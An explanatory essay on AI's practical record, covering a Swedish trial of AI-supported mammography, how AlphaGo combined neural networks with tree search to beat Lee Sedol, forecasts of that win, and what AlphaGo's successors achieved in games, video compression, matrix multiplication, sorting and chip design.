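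Earlier results from the same trial had shown 44% less reading work for radiologists and 29% more cancers detected, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. (The headline is wrong about interval cancers, which are those found between screenings.)

The improvement from 73.8% to 80.5% came with about 80 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer appearing before the next one. These are estimates based on the published rates and the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, which imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it, while about 82 and 93 appeared between screenings. Some of the other extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that a later screening would have caught, or that would never have caused harm. However, the improvement held for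 invasive cancers and not for those still confined to where they began, which makes it less likely that the extra cases were mostly harmless. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

The reduction in workload is easier to interpret, but it depends partly on Sweden's practice of having two radiologists read each mammogram. A country where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram would have no second reading to eliminate.

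### Great benchmarks and little impact?

In August 2026, seven months after the Swedish results, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter argued in *AI for Healthcare* that medical AI does very well on benchmarks but has minimal impact on patients or costs. Reiter thinks benchmarks can only weed out bad systems, and that medicine should expect randomised trials. Hospitals had not demanded such a trial when they bought Watson for Oncology. The Swedish trial meets Reiter's standard, but it was the only completed randomised trial of AI-supported mammography when its results came out, so it does little to weaken his complaint that such evidence is rare.

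Another of Reiter's reasons is that real patients and records are messier than test questions. In one 2026 study, language models answered medical queries well when researchers entered them directly or simulated the patient, but did poorly with real people, who forget and misunderstand things. The Swedish software's task was easier in this respect, because it dealt with standard images and did not have to question anyone.

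Reiter also finds the benefits disappointing where doctors have adopted AI on a large scale. Millions of doctors use programs that draft notes of their consultations. In a 2022 study, one such program reduced the time spent writing reports by 9%. Language models then improved enormously, but the best program in a 2025 study reduced it by only 9.5%. If writing takes a tenth of a doctor's day, this saves about 1% of the day. A doctor still has to check every draft, however good the model is. The Swedish software saved much more work because many mammograms no longer went to a second radiologist.

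## AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol: how it was done and what people said it meant

For eighteen years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, no computer could beat a professional at full-size Go without a head start. AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, did so in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the top player of the previous decade, by four games to one. The program combined convolutional networks like those that had won the ImageNet contest, self-play like TD-Gammon's, and a search method that Go programs already used.

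### Why the chess methods failed at Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. The stones never move, but a player can capture opposing stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player can have more than 250 possible moves on each turn, compared with about 40 in chess (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, *Go-bot, Go*, 2014).

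The number of possible moves in Go makes deep search impractical. Suppose a machine examines 126 million positions a second, as Deep Blue did, and always tries the best move first. With 30 moves to choose from at each turn, it could search twelve single moves deep in about 12 seconds. With 250 moves, the same search would take about 45 days.

Schaeffer and his co-authors thought that scoring positions was an even bigger problem. A chess program can roughly score a position by adding up the values of the pieces. Go stones are all alike, and their value depends on which groups will survive, which may not become clear until much later. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (Igami, 2017) points out that even professionals cannot say precisely what distinguishes a good position from a bad one. Nobody could write a list of values for Go like the one Deep Blue's team had made for chess.

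### Monte Carlo tree search

From about 2005, Go programmers avoided scoring unfinished positions by having the program play random moves for both sides until the game ended, when it is easy to see who won, and repeat this many times. If random games that start with move A end in a win 73% of the time, and those that start with move B only 54%, A is probably better.

Monte Carlo tree search also keeps a tree of the positions it has examined. Each simulation follows the tree down to its edge, plays a random game from there, and adds the result to the record of every position along the way. The program runs more simulations on moves that have done well, but also tries some it has hardly examined. At the end it usually chooses the move with the most wins rather than the highest winning percentage, because a move that won 65,000 of 100,000 games is a safer choice than one that won 7 of 10.

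In 2009 a program of this kind, Fuego, beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's best players, on a small 9-by-9 board. On the full board, Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone beat a top professional who had given it a four-stone handicap, roughly four free moves at the start. Progress then slowed. Random games are a crude guide, since a group of stones may survive random attacks and still be lost against a good player.

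### The networks in AlphaGo

AlphaGo used neural networks to suggest moves and to judge positions. DeepMind trained the policy network, which suggested moves, on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server, until it could predict the human player's next move 57% of the time. The previous record was 44%, according to Silver and Hassabis (2016) in *AlphaGo*. Igami reports that the human's move was among the network's top five choices almost 90% of the time, so a search could safely ignore most of the 250 possible moves.

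The network processed the board much like a small image, but its designers also gave it some knowledge of Go. Its inputs included how many stones a move would capture and whether the move would work in a "ladder", a common pattern in which one player chases the other's stones across the board (Plaat 2026, *Learning to Play*).

A network trained to predict human moves won't necessarily choose the moves most likely to win, so DeepMind made a copy of it and had the copy play more than a million games against earlier versions of itself. Training made the copy more likely to repeat moves from games it won and less likely to repeat moves from games it lost. This rule counts every move in a won game as good, even the blunders, but over many games the better moves appear more often in wins.

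DeepMind next used the improved network to solve the scoring problem. The network played another 30 million games against itself, and the team took one position and the final result from each. A second network, the value network, learned to predict the result from the position, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The team used only one position per game because consecutive positions differ by a single stone and share the same result. When the team had trained the value network on whole games, it memorised them and predicted poorly on new positions. According to Igami, Go programmers had thought a useful scoring function was impossible.

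AlphaGo also used a much simpler policy to play simulated games to the end. It predicted only 24% of human moves, but it chose a move in two millionths of a second, about 1,500 times faster than the policy network.

### One step of the search

During a game, AlphaGo ran a Monte Carlo tree search that used all of these parts. At each position in the tree, it followed the move with the highest score under a rule that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives for a later version of the program, AlphaGo Zero:

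score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move, and N is the number of those simulations. P is the probability that the policy network assigns to the move, and "total visits" is the number of simulations through all the moves from that position. The constant c sets how readily the search tries moves with few visits. Plaat reports that AlphaGo used a value of 5 for c.

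Suppose AlphaGo has run 16 simulations from a position with three possible moves. (The numbers for the moves are invented.)

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus for exploration | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 11 | 0.2 | 5 × 0.6 × 4 / 12 = 1.0 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.1 | 5 × 0.3 × 4 / 5 = 1.2 | 1.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.3 | 5 × 0.1 × 4 / 2 = 1.0 | 0.7 |

A has the best average so far, but the search follows B because it has visited B less often than the policy network's probability would suggest. It continues down the tree in the same way until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated.

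The value network gives that position 0.2, slightly in AlphaGo's favour. The fast policy then plays the game to the end and AlphaGo loses, which counts as −1. AlphaGo weights the two estimates equally, so the position's value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.4.

Finally, the search passes this value back up the tree. B's average falls from 0.1 to (4 × 0.1 − 0.4) / 5 = 0, and its visits rise to 5. All three moves now have an exploration bonus of about 1.03, so the search next follows A, the move with the highest average. The policy network therefore strongly influences where the search looks first, but the search chooses a move less often if it keeps leading to bad results.

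### The strength of the parts

DeepMind also tested parts of the system separately. One opponent was Pachi, a free program that used Monte Carlo tree search without deep learning.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Policy network trained on human moves, no search | Won 11% of games against Pachi |
| Policy network after self-play, no search | Won 85% against Pachi and 80% against the network trained on human moves |
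| Full program on one machine | Won all but one of 500 games against other programs |
| Full program, with opponents given four free moves | Won 77% against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi |

The second result is striking because the network chose each move without looking ahead. A set of *AlphaGo tutorial slides* puts the network at about 3-dan amateur, the level of a good club player, and search added the rest of AlphaGo's strength.

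AlphaGo's search took its suggestions from the weaker policy network, which was trained only on human moves. This was probably because people play a variety of promising moves, while self-play had taught the stronger network to concentrate on a single best move (Shaheen, Badr and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games*). A search needs several candidates to compare. Plaat still finds the choice surprising and thinks nobody fully understands it. Self-play mattered in the matches mainly through the value network, which worked better when DeepMind trained it on games played by the stronger policy network.

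The standard single-machine version ran on 48 ordinary processors and 8 graphics processors. DeepMind also ran the program across many machines, using 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. This raised its Elo rating by about 200 points, which means it should win about three-quarters of its games against the single-machine version. The version that played Lee used 48 of Google's own chips for neural networks.

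### The matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

AlphaGo played its first professional opponent, the European champion Fan Hui, behind closed doors in London in October 2015. It won all five formal games but lost two of five informal games played with less time per move. When DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, Gary Marcus pointed out that Fan ranked only 633rd in the world. Lee Sedol was a much stronger opponent, and he said he was confident of winning.

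The match took place in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016, with a prize of $1 million. AlphaGo won the first three games, Lee won the fourth, and AlphaGo won the fifth. DeepMind gave the prize to charity.

AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game became the most famous of the match. Almost all commentators said no human would have played it, and DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a person doing so at 1 in 10,000. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, by the computer scientist Sarah Dean (2026), explains that this figure came from the policy network trained on human moves. At that probability, and with the exploration constant c set to 5, a move the search had never tried would have a bonus of only 0.05 after 10,000 simulations. The policy network therefore steered the search away from move 37, and AlphaGo could have chosen it only because the simulations and the value network favoured it.

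Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game. He said afterwards that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move had changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." In the documentary about the match, a DeepMind engineer calls AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program". Dean largely agrees, because the team built AlphaGo from methods she now teaches. The two remarks are compatible, since Lee was judging the move and the engineer was describing the code.

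In the fourth game Lee played a brilliant 78th move, and AlphaGo resigned about a hundred moves later. The loss showed that a very strong player could still find positions the program handled badly.

Five games are too few to establish who was stronger. If AlphaGo and Lee had been evenly matched, AlphaGo would still have had about a 19% chance of winning at least four. The evidence became firmer in May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0.

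### Did the win come a decade early?

Silver and Hassabis wrote in January 2016 that experts had expected to wait at least another ten years for a computer to beat an elite professional. The best-known source of this often-repeated claim is the forecast by Coulom, who developed the Go program Crazy Stone. Oremus (2016) recalled in *A Computer Has Beaten a Human Champion at Go. What Next?* that in May 2014 Wired reported a guess of ten years from Crazy Stone's makers and warned that even this might be too optimistic. That forecast put the win in about 2024, eight years later than it happened.

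Other forecasters expected it sooner. Just before the Lee match, the policy researcher Miles Brundage collected several predictions in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) and argued that the victory over Fan was less sudden than it looked.

| Forecaster | Made | Computer would beat the best players by |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshi Yamashita, extending the trend in program strength | 2011 | 2015 |
| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | About 2024 |
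| Michael Bowling, who had built a leading poker program | 2015 | 2020 at the latest |

Yamashita was off by about a year. Bowling was right, although his forecast allowed a wide margin. Brundage knew of no careful survey of experts, and thought that people who said the win came a decade early had picked the forecasts that made it look most surprising.

The trend depends on which years are measured. In 1997 the leading program, Handtalk, won two of three games against trainee professionals who gave it 11 stones, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. By 2014 Crazy Stone needed only four stones against a top professional. At that rate, seven stones in 17 years, programs would have needed almost ten more years to gain the last four, which agrees with Coulom's guess. This rough calculation is too pessimistic because a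 top professional is stronger than a trainee, so the real gain was more than seven stones. Yamashita made his forecast after several years of unusually fast progress with Monte Carlo tree search, so his trend was steeper.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), published by the research group AI Impacts, finds that programs took at least 30 years to go from beating human beginners, which they could do by 1987, to superhuman play, which it dates to 2017. For nearly all of that time they played at amateur level. AlphaGo then beat Fan, who held the second-lowest of the nine professional ranks, and five months later it beat Lee. The best players are closer together on the rating scale than weaker ones, so a program improving at a steady rate would pass through the professional ranks quickly. Grace's data therefore help explain AlphaGo's rapid final climb, but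 they are too sparse to show when it should have happened.

Brundage thought hardware and effort explained much of the jump. With 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. Across the versions DeepMind tested, changes in hardware alone raised its Elo rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, roughly the difference between an amateur and a professional. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook's rival program was the work of one or two. The field was already speeding up before DeepMind announced its result. Facebook's program had gained two or three amateur ranks in a few months, and a new version of Zen had also improved, reportedly because its makers had added neural networks.

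Brundage also made a forecast from DeepMind's own tests, in which AlphaGo had only two seconds per move. He extended the trend to about five minutes per move, close to what it would have against Lee, and got a rating near 3,500. That was about Lee's level, without counting any improvements to the program since October. He concluded that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning.

Hardware can't be the whole explanation, though. AlphaGo's policy network beat Pachi without any search, so the team had improved the methods as well. The best way to separate the two effects would have been to run Crazy Stone on a comparable cluster, but nobody had done that.

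On this evidence, the win came perhaps a few years earlier than past progress suggested. Coulom's forecast failed mainly because Go programming stopped being a field of small teams with modest computers. The match showed more about what a large company could achieve with deep learning than about progress at a fixed level of effort. It was also weaker evidence of broad change than the talk of a lost decade implied, because a team with these resources might well have won at Go even if practical applications were still far away.

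### What people expected in 2016

DeepMind's main claim was that AlphaGo's methods were general. Deep Blue's builders had set its chess values by hand, while AlphaGo had learned from games. Silver and Hassabis hoped people could one day extend the methods to problems such as modelling the climate and analysing complex diseases.

In Business Insider's *Google's Go win was a massive step forward for AI*, Marcus asked whether anyone could take the technology "out of the game world and into the real world". The article said DeepMind had medical diagnosis and weather patterns in mind as uses, and noted that IBM was already struggling to earn what it had expected from Watson. Martin Müller, one of Fuego's developers, told Business Insider that AlphaGo was "not Skynet", the hostile computer in the Terminator films, but "a Go program".

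Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, had called Go a microcosm of the real world. Oremus objected that both players can see the whole board and have the same exactly defined goal, which is rarely true in life. Fixed rules also let AlphaGo produce as much experience as it needed by playing against itself. It could play 30 million games and know the result of each, but a hospital can't learn which patients would recover by simulating 30 million treatments. Tesauro had given much the same warning about backgammon twenty years earlier.

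Brundage's view fell between the two sides. He thought deep reinforcement learning, the combination of neural networks and learning by trial and error, was fairly general, since researchers had already applied it to Atari games, robots and dialogue. But each resulting system was narrow. AlphaGo could only play Go, so any wider impact would have to come from reusing its techniques in other systems. He also noted that its designers included experts in computer Go, whose knowledge had shaped the method. He said in advance that he would be persuaded the methods were more general if a program reached AlphaGo's level by self-play alone, or if the same kinds of network achieved superhuman play in other games.

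Most of the other predictions had no deadline and no stated test. Ten years is a reasonable period for judging them, and each can be given a test:

| Expectation in 2016 | What would confirm it by 2026 |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo's methods are general | A program with the same main parts beats existing methods on a problem that isn't a game |
| The technology can leave the game world | An organisation uses such a program in its ordinary work and measures a gain |
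| Go is too unlike real life for the methods to carry over widely | The successes are nearly all on problems with exact rules and cheap simulation |
| The methods will help with medical diagnosis | Doctors use a program based on them, and a trial shows that patients benefit |
| They will improve virtual assistants, such as those on phones | A widely used assistant works measurably better because of them |
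| They will improve climate modelling | Climate scientists adopt them and get more accurate or faster models |

In the last three tests, a system counts as technique reuse from the Go match only if it uses what AlphaGo added, such as learning from self-play or a search guided by policy and value networks. Oremus suggested virtual assistants and medical diagnostics as uses for neural networks in general, which were already spreading through industry after the ImageNet result of 2012. A hospital program that only labels scans would support that broader prediction but would not count as technique reuse.

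## What came of AlphaGo and the game-playing systems after it

Within two years of the match against Lee Sedol, DeepMind had met both conditions Miles Brundage had set in advance for calling AlphaGo's methods more general. One new program became stronger than AlphaGo through self-play alone, and another used the same kind of network to win at chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Practical use took longer, and most of the gains DeepMind has reported are a few per cent.

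### From AlphaGo Zero to MuZero

Each of AlphaGo's three main successors did without something that people had supplied to the one before.

| Program | What it no longer needed |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games, hand-designed Go inputs, a separate value network, and fast simulated games played to the end |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Features designed for Go, such as rotating the board to get extra training positions |
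| MuZero (2019) | The rules of the game when looking ahead |

AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and, after three days of training, won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). Its single network gave each move a probability and estimated the final result. The program chose its self-play moves with a tree search, and the network learned from what the search found. If the network gave a move a probability of 30% but the search looked ahead and spent 60% of its simulations on that move, training pushed the network's figure towards 60%. The next search then started from better suggestions and produced better figures for the network to learn from.

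AlphaZero learned in the same way. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and v is the network's estimate of it. For each move, π is the share of the search's simulations that went to that move, and p is the probability the network assigned to it. The last term keeps the network's weights, θ, from growing too large.

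In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero was much closer than Deep Blue to the selective kind of program that Shannon had preferred in 1950.

Chess programmers objected to the match conditions. Stockfish had exactly one minute for every move, so it could not save time for difficult positions, and it had little memory for storing results. DeepMind then ran a 1,000-game match under conditions closer to a tournament's, and AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. AlphaZero reportedly passed Stockfish after only four hours of training, but DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's chips to generate the practice games, which would have taken one chip more than two years.

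DeepMind used one general method but trained a separate network for each game, and Plaat notes that a network trained on shogi could not play Go well. Gary Marcus disputed the claim that AlphaZero had learned from a blank slate. He pointed out that people had built in the tree search and that the program could not adapt to a variation of a game without more training.

AlphaZero was given the rules, so it could work out exactly which position would follow each move, but few practical problems come with exact rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which learns its own model. One part of the network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers. Another part predicts how those numbers will change after a given move, and a third uses them to estimate the best next move and the final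 result. The model only has to predict what matters for choosing a move, not what the screen will look like.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and beat the previous best program on 42 of 57 Atari video games. But it used about 20 billion frames of play for each Atari game, more than ten years at normal speed. Although it could plan without knowing the rules, it still needed somewhere to practise where mistakes did no harm. The method also did not cover games with hidden information, such as poker.

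### Video compression and data centres

YouTube was the first to use MuZero outside games. Compression software must divide a limited number of bits among the frames of each video. If it uses too many on a person sitting still, it will have too few for the sports highlights that follow. Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, treated setting each frame's share as a move in a game. There was no opponent, so MuZero competed against its own past results on the same video. It won if it stayed within the limit and produced a better picture than before.

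On 3,062 test clips, MuZero's files were on average 6.28% smaller than the standard software's at the same quality. Google DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports a saving of about 4% on part of YouTube's live traffic. In 2016 Marcus had asked whether anyone could take AlphaGo's technology out of the game world, and YouTube had now done so. Anton Zhernov, who worked on the project, told Fortune (2022) that it was "one tiny step into the real world".

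Researchers also used MuZero to decide which data a machine-learning program should keep in a chip's small, fast memory and which in its larger, slower one. Engineers had written rules for this. Wang, Sazanovich and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Memory Mapping Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried MuZero on 60 programs and made 33 faster, but the average gain was only 0.59%. Combining MuZero with the engineers' rules raised the average gain to 4.05%, probably because the rules could take over where MuZero did badly. Sarah Dean writes that MuZero improved memory allocation by about 4%, but that figure seems to be for the combination.

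Google also tried AlphaZero on scheduling jobs in its data centres, where it reduced the share of underused hardware by up to 19%, according to Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023). The 19% is the best result from trials, not an average or a result from regular use.

Google's better-known saving, on cooling those data centres, did not come from AlphaGo. In July 2016, four months after the Lee match, DeepMind announced that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. The system used neural networks trained on past sensor readings to predict how efficiently a data centre would run under different settings. Jim Gao, a Google engineer, had described a similar network in 2014. In 2018 Google let a newer version control the cooling directly. It also predicted the effects of possible settings, then chose among the safe ones. DeepMind's descriptions of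 the two systems mention neither self-play nor tree search.

### Faster multiplication and sorting

AlphaTensor, a version of AlphaZero, searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, the tables of numbers that neural networks and much scientific software depend on. The usual way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that takes 49.

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for a better way to multiply matrices into a puzzle. The puzzle starts with a three-dimensional block of numbers that represents the whole calculation. Each move subtracts a simple pattern, which corresponds to one multiplication, and the goal is to reduce every number to zero in as few moves as possible. These puzzles are hard to solve, but anyone can create one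 with a known solution by adding random patterns together. The team trained their program, AlphaTensor, on many such examples as well as on its own attempts, and the mixture worked much better than either alone.

AlphaTensor found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications instead of the 49 in Strassen's method, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, in which 1 + 1 = 0. The reduction grows for larger matrices because a program can split them into blocks and apply the method repeatedly. For matrices 4,096 numbers wide, it can apply the method six times, which leaves (47/49)⁶, or about 78%, of the multiplications in Strassen's method. Neural networks use ordinary arithmetic, in which AlphaTensor did not improve on 49 for 4-by-4 matrices. It did reduce the number for some other sizes, for instance from 80 to 76 for multiplying a 4-by-5 matrix by a 5-by-5 one.

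Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer improved another of AlphaTensor's records. AlphaTensor had reduced the number of multiplications used to multiply two 5-by-5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 to 96. Kauers and Moosbauer started from its solution and reached 95, an early case of outsiders using AlphaTensor's results.

AlphaDev, another extension of AlphaZero, wrote short sorting routines in the basic instructions a processor carries out. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, rewarded it for routines that were correct and fast. Its routine for three items used 17 instructions instead of 18, and its routine for five used 42 instead of 46. For four items it only matched the best human version. One saving came in a step where a standard routine looked for the smallest of A, B and C. An earlier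 step had already ensured that B was no larger than C, so AlphaDev's version only compared A with B.

DeepMind added the routines to a widely used library for the programming language C++. Its first announcement, Google DeepMind (2023), said that sorting became up to 70% faster for short lists and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items. Five days later, a DeepMind post on MuZero, AlphaZero and AlphaDev gave the first figure as 70%, without "up to".

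The gap between 70% and 1.7% is unsurprising, because a program sorts a long list by dividing it repeatedly and uses the short routines only at the end. If those routines took 4% of the running time (an invented figure), making them 70% faster would remove about two-fifths of that, or 1.6% of the total.

The 70% gain for short lists is relative to the library's old code. AlphaDev's routines took only 4% to 6% less time than the best human routines for lists of up to three, four or five items. So most of the 70% gain probably came from replacing the old code with a faster kind that people already knew how to write. Neri (2023) later tested a plain C++ routine for three items in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*. It had one more instruction than AlphaDev's, but AlphaDev's took about 6% longer.

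Other programmers have reused the idea. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) reports that one standard sorting method ran 2.4 times as fast with such routines built in. That result was for lists of 25,000 items that were already in order, and the routines worked only on one family of processors.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

Google's AlphaChip places the large blocks of a computer chip one at a time and gets a score based largely on how much wiring the layout needs. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported in Nature in 2021 that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as human experts' or better.

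Andrew Kahng's team at the University of California, San Diego, tested the method in 2023 using code that Google had released. Commercial software generally did better, and so did simulated annealing, a much older method that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting those that make the layout worse. A group inside Google had also criticised the original comparison, but Google declined to publish the group's paper. Goldie, Mirhoseini and their colleague Jeff Dean replied that Kahng's team had not pre-trained AlphaChip on other chips and had used far less computing power. Nature investigated the original paper and let it stand, with an addendum in 2024.

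Google says it has used AlphaChip's layouts in three generations of its AI chips, with wiring about 3% to 6% shorter than in human experts' layouts. This is good evidence of direct use, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Google has not released those designs, so outsiders can't check what a good commercial program would have done with the same blocks.

Sarah Dean lists AlphaChip among the systems that adapted AlphaGo's method. AlphaChip learns by trial and error, but its link to AlphaGo is weaker than AlphaTensor's or AlphaDev's because it uses neither self-play nor tree search.

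### Poker, Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Other programs beat people at games that seemed closer to life than Go, because players can't see everything or must act in real time.

| Program and game | Result | What helped the program |
|---|---|---|
| Libratus, two-player poker (2017) | Beat four professionals over 120,000 hands | Both sides began every hand with the same number of chips |
| Pluribus, six-player poker (2019) | Beat professionals over 10,000 hands | Everyone began every hand with the same number of chips |
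| AlphaStar, StarCraft II (2018–19) | Beat two professionals in private, then lost a live game to one of them | In the private games it could view the whole map at once |
| OpenAI Five, Dota 2 (2019) | Beat OG, the world champions | The teams chose from a reduced set of characters |

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University developed Libratus and Pluribus. Luck matters so much in poker that even 10,000 hands left some doubt about whether Pluribus was better than its opponents. It won an estimated 48 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. If it had been no better than its opponents, it would still have had about a 3% chance of doing that well.

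The video game results depended heavily on the interface. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI Five received the health and strength of every visible unit as numbers, while a person had to click on units one by one. AlphaStar could direct many units at once with great precision. For the live game, DeepMind made AlphaStar move its view around the map, and it lost. Later in 2019, a new version with the same restriction and a speed limit ranked above 99.8% of active players, which was better evidence of skill than the first matches.

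OpenAI also let the public play against its Dota program for four days. The program won 99.4% of competitive games, but one team found a way to beat it ten times in a row.

Canaan and colleagues conclude that no contest between people and machines can be completely fair. Fairness matters when comparing a program's judgement with a person's, but it matters less in practical use, where fast and precise control would be an advantage.

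### What language models took from the games

OpenAI trained its Dota program with proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which its researchers had published in 2017. PPO is a policy-gradient method, like the one in AlphaGo's self-play, but it limits how much each update changes the program's choices. Suppose a program had a 10% chance of making a move that turned out well. With a typical limit of 20%, raising that chance above 12% in one update brings no further gain.

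In 2022 OpenAI used PPO, which it had also used in its Dota project, to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People ranked the model's answers, a second network learned to predict their rankings, and PPO made the better answers more likely. But OpenAI had PPO before its Dota victories, and policy-gradient methods were at least 24 years old when AlphaGo beat Lee. The Dota project added evidence that PPO kept working with far more computing power.

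Reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer, learn in a similar way. Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem four times and gets it right once. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, the average score is 0.25. The right attempt scored 0.75 above average, so training makes its steps more likely and makes those of the three wrong attempts slightly less likely.

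AlphaGo's tree search did not carry over to language models as easily as its reinforcement learning. In its 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had tried a search inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero and given it up. A sentence can continue in far more ways than a game of Go, and DeepSeek could not train a reliable network to judge half-finished answers. R1's success came from reinforcement learning without the search.

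Work on poker showed how much a program could gain from calculating during play. Brown's earlier poker programs had played almost instantly from a strategy worked out in advance, and one of them lost to professionals in 2015. Libratus stopped to calculate during difficult hands. Brown later said that giving a program 20 seconds to calculate helped as much as making its stored strategy 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on o1, the company's first reasoning model, which also did better when given more time. Libratus's calculations were specific to poker, so only Brown's experience and the general idea carried over.

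### Hassabis and Dean on AlphaGo's legacy

In *From games to biology and beyond*, written for the tenth anniversary of the match, Hassabis (2026) credited AlphaGo with many later successes. He wrote that DeepMind had since applied its "groundbreaking approach" to many areas of science and mathematics, including in AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements, and AlphaEvolve, which improves computer code. He also wrote that predicting the shapes of proteins, which AlphaFold does, was the first scientific problem DeepMind took on after AlphaGo had shown what was possible. Dean agrees that AlphaProof descends from AlphaGo, but she wrote in November 2026 that AlphaFold, AlphaEvolve and the programming system AlphaCode do not seem to, despite their names.

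The designs of these systems mostly support Dean:

| System | Connection with AlphaGo's methods |
|---|---|
| AlphaTensor, AlphaDev | Versions of AlphaZero, with its network-guided tree search |
| YouTube compression, memory allocation | Versions of MuZero |
| AlphaProof | Combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning and search |
| AlphaFold | Learned from known protein structures, without self-play or a tree search |
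| AlphaCode | A language model writes many programs, and tests remove most of them |
| AlphaEvolve | Language models suggest changes to code, and the system builds on those that score well |

AlphaEvolve is the hardest case for Hassabis. He says it had "its own Move 37 moment" when it found a new way to multiply matrices. Its 2025 algorithm multiplies 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's. AlphaTensor had beaten Strassen's count for matrices of this size only in arithmetic modulo 2. DeepMind made the further progress after switching to a different method.

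Hassabis's account of AlphaFold is easier to defend because it is mainly about confidence and priorities. He writes that the win in Seoul convinced him that the technology was ready for science. If so, AlphaGo helped bring about AlphaFold by motivating work at DeepMind. In 2017 he and David Silver had hoped that "similar techniques" might help with protein folding, saving energy and finding new materials. AI did help with protein folding, but the techniques were different from AlphaGo's.

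Retellings often omit this distinction. Predicting a protein's structure involves no opponent, and AlphaFold did not learn through self-play. However, a Taiwanese news article, 吳 (2026), *從擊敗棋王到攻克科學難題 DeepMind解密AI學習進化史*, says that DeepMind produced AlphaFold by extending AlphaGo's self-play to science.

Reasoning models fall somewhere in between. Hassabis says that the latest versions of Gemini, Google's main AI model, use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but he doesn't say which. Companies clearly use reinforcement learning in training reasoning models, but the method is much older than AlphaGo.

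In 2016, some people thought Go was too unlike real life for AlphaGo's methods to spread widely, and they were largely right about where those methods would work. AlphaTensor's puzzle has exact rules, and a computer can easily test a sorting routine or compress a video many times. Neither Hassabis nor Dean names a medical diagnosis tool or a climate model that uses self-play or AlphaGo's kind of search.

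### Investment and government plans

South Korea provides the clearest evidence that the match drew money to AI. Two days after the last game, the government announced it would spend 1 trillion won, about $860 million, on AI over five years. President Park Geun-hye gave the win as a reason, saying the country was lucky to have learned the importance of AI from the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. The announcement doesn't show how much of the money was new.

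AlphaGo is often called China's "Sputnik moment", a phrase that the investor Kai-Fu Lee popularised. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, 16 months earlier, is a more plausible influence on the plan than its win over Ke Jie, the Chinese champion. The Ke Jie match took place less than two months before the plan was published, and a national plan takes longer than that to prepare. Two professors who had advised the government told the New York Times that the Lee Sedol match had been a sort of Sputnik moment.

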